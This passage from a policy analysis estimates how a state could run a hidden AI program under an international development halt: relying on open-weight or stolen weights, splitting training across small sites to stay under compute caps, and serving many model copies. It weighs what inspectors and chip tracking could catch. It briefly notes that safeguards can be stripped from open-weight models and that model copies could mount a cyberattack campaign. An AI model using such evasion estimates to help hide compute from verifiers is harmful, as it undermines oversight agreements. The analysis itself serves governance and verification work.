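Recent restrictions should show how much the followers depend on outside help. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes three American inputs that Chinese companies relied on: smuggled chips, chips rented just outside China, and the output of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American companies moved to block all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, that would suggest outside help accounted for much of the difference between the formula and the measurements. A hidden facility couldn't rent monitored chips abroad,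 and it might lose access to foreign models too. The original threefold rate may then describe an isolated program better than the record of today's followers does.

### Starting from someone else's model

A state could start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. If open-weight models still trail the best models by less than a year in 2029, a state using the disguised surface building would spend two or three years on construction and eight months of work to produce a worse model than it could download for free. Construction speed would then have little effect on the state's starting point and would mainly affect how soon it could improve the downloaded model or run many copies of it.

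Improving a model can take far less compute than creating one. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of compute. MIRI's proposed agreement would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would reach in about 42 minutes.

Stolen weights could give the state an even better start, since its lag would be zero on the day of the theft. Lohn thinks there is now more reason to steal them, because the best models offer a tactical advantage in cybersecurity and companies have withheld some of them from the public. The leading AI companies are also fairly new and have little experience with sophisticated espionage.

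The main reply is that a copied model goes out of date if the frontier keeps moving. A model stolen in 2029 would be two years old in 2031, and the thieves would need chips, data and skilled people to improve it. Better security can also prevent theft, and governments can restrict the publication of models. The Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

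This reply is much weaker under an agreement that halts frontier development, because the copy doesn't become outdated. An agreement also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Negotiators who plan a halt would therefore have to secure the leading companies' weights before it takes effect, and the analyst should assume that any hidden program has at least the best open-weight model available on that date.

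### Splitting the training run

If a state could train a model across many small sites, it might not need a hidden facility of 100,000 H100e. Ordinary training requires very fast connections between chips, which is one reason developers build large data centers. Newer techniques exchange much less data, so groups of chips in different places can work on the same model over slower connections.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled splitting the work this way and found that the losses rise steeply with scale. Each group trains its own copy of the AI model, and the copies drift apart, so combining them wastes part of the work. Going from MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁶, the level above which California's main AI law applies, multiplies the compute by 100 but the hardware cost by more than 2,000. Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Splitting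 the work is therefore a poor way to match the leading models, though a more plausible way to exceed a low legal limit. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the largest published experiments, and Rahman expects that better techniques could reduce the losses.

MIRI, Rahman's employer, has already changed its proposed agreement in response. According to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), states would have to register groups of chips by memory as well as speed. The paper estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run, which would also need five times as many sites. Chip tracking would limit the supply of hardware, and inspectors could visit suspicious places. A frontier-scale operation would also need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might report it.

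MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a state could keep such a network secret. MIRI is defending its own proposal, but arithmetic supports this claim for large networks. If each site has an independent 1% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that all sites stay hidden for that year is 37% for 100 sites and 0.004% for 1,000. The argument is weaker for small networks, and finding one site may not prove what it was for or reveal where the others are.

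### Using the site for research

A hidden program might also use its chips to look for better methods. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s could do about 60 training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's, so the program could experiment extensively with models that are already useful.

Using some of the site's computing time for experiments can be worth more than putting all of it into a single large run. If the program uses half its computing time this way, the final model will be better only if the experiments more than double the efficiency of its methods. Frontier companies occasionally find gains that large, and each further doubling would reduce the lag by about 3.6 months.

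But the largest frontier companies do the same kind of research with perhaps 50 times as many chips, so they can test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one. The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI-driven research would take about six times as long with a tenth of the compute also suggests that a hidden site would progress more slowly. While frontier companies are free to keep advancing, research at a hidden site is more likely to slow the rate at which it falls behind than to let it catch up. Under a halt, the site could make progress that nobody else was making. Inspectors also couldn't assume that they had until the end of one long training run to act, because research can produce useful results at any time.

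### Training a model and running it at scale

Running a trained model also takes chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run its models rather than train them, according to Outlook Business. A program with enough compute to train a good model may therefore lack the compute to serve it to a large economy.

A hidden facility with 100,000 H100s could process roughly 8.6 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a small unit of text. That is only about a fifth of the volume at Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers and processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The estimate assumes a model that uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 10¹¹ operations. It also assumes that the chips sustain a tenth of their 16-bit speed, to allow for the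 lower efficiency of running models. At that rate, they process about 100 million tokens a second.

The same capacity would be large for a military or intelligence service. It would support around a million copies of the model working at once, each at 100 tokens a second. Even a site of 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 copies, enough for a serious cyberattack campaign. Both estimates could be off by several times, because running a model also depends heavily on memory.

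A state that wanted more capacity could copy the finished model to its declared data centers. Inspectors who only counted the chips in those buildings would miss this, so an agreement would also need to give them some way to check which models the chips were running.
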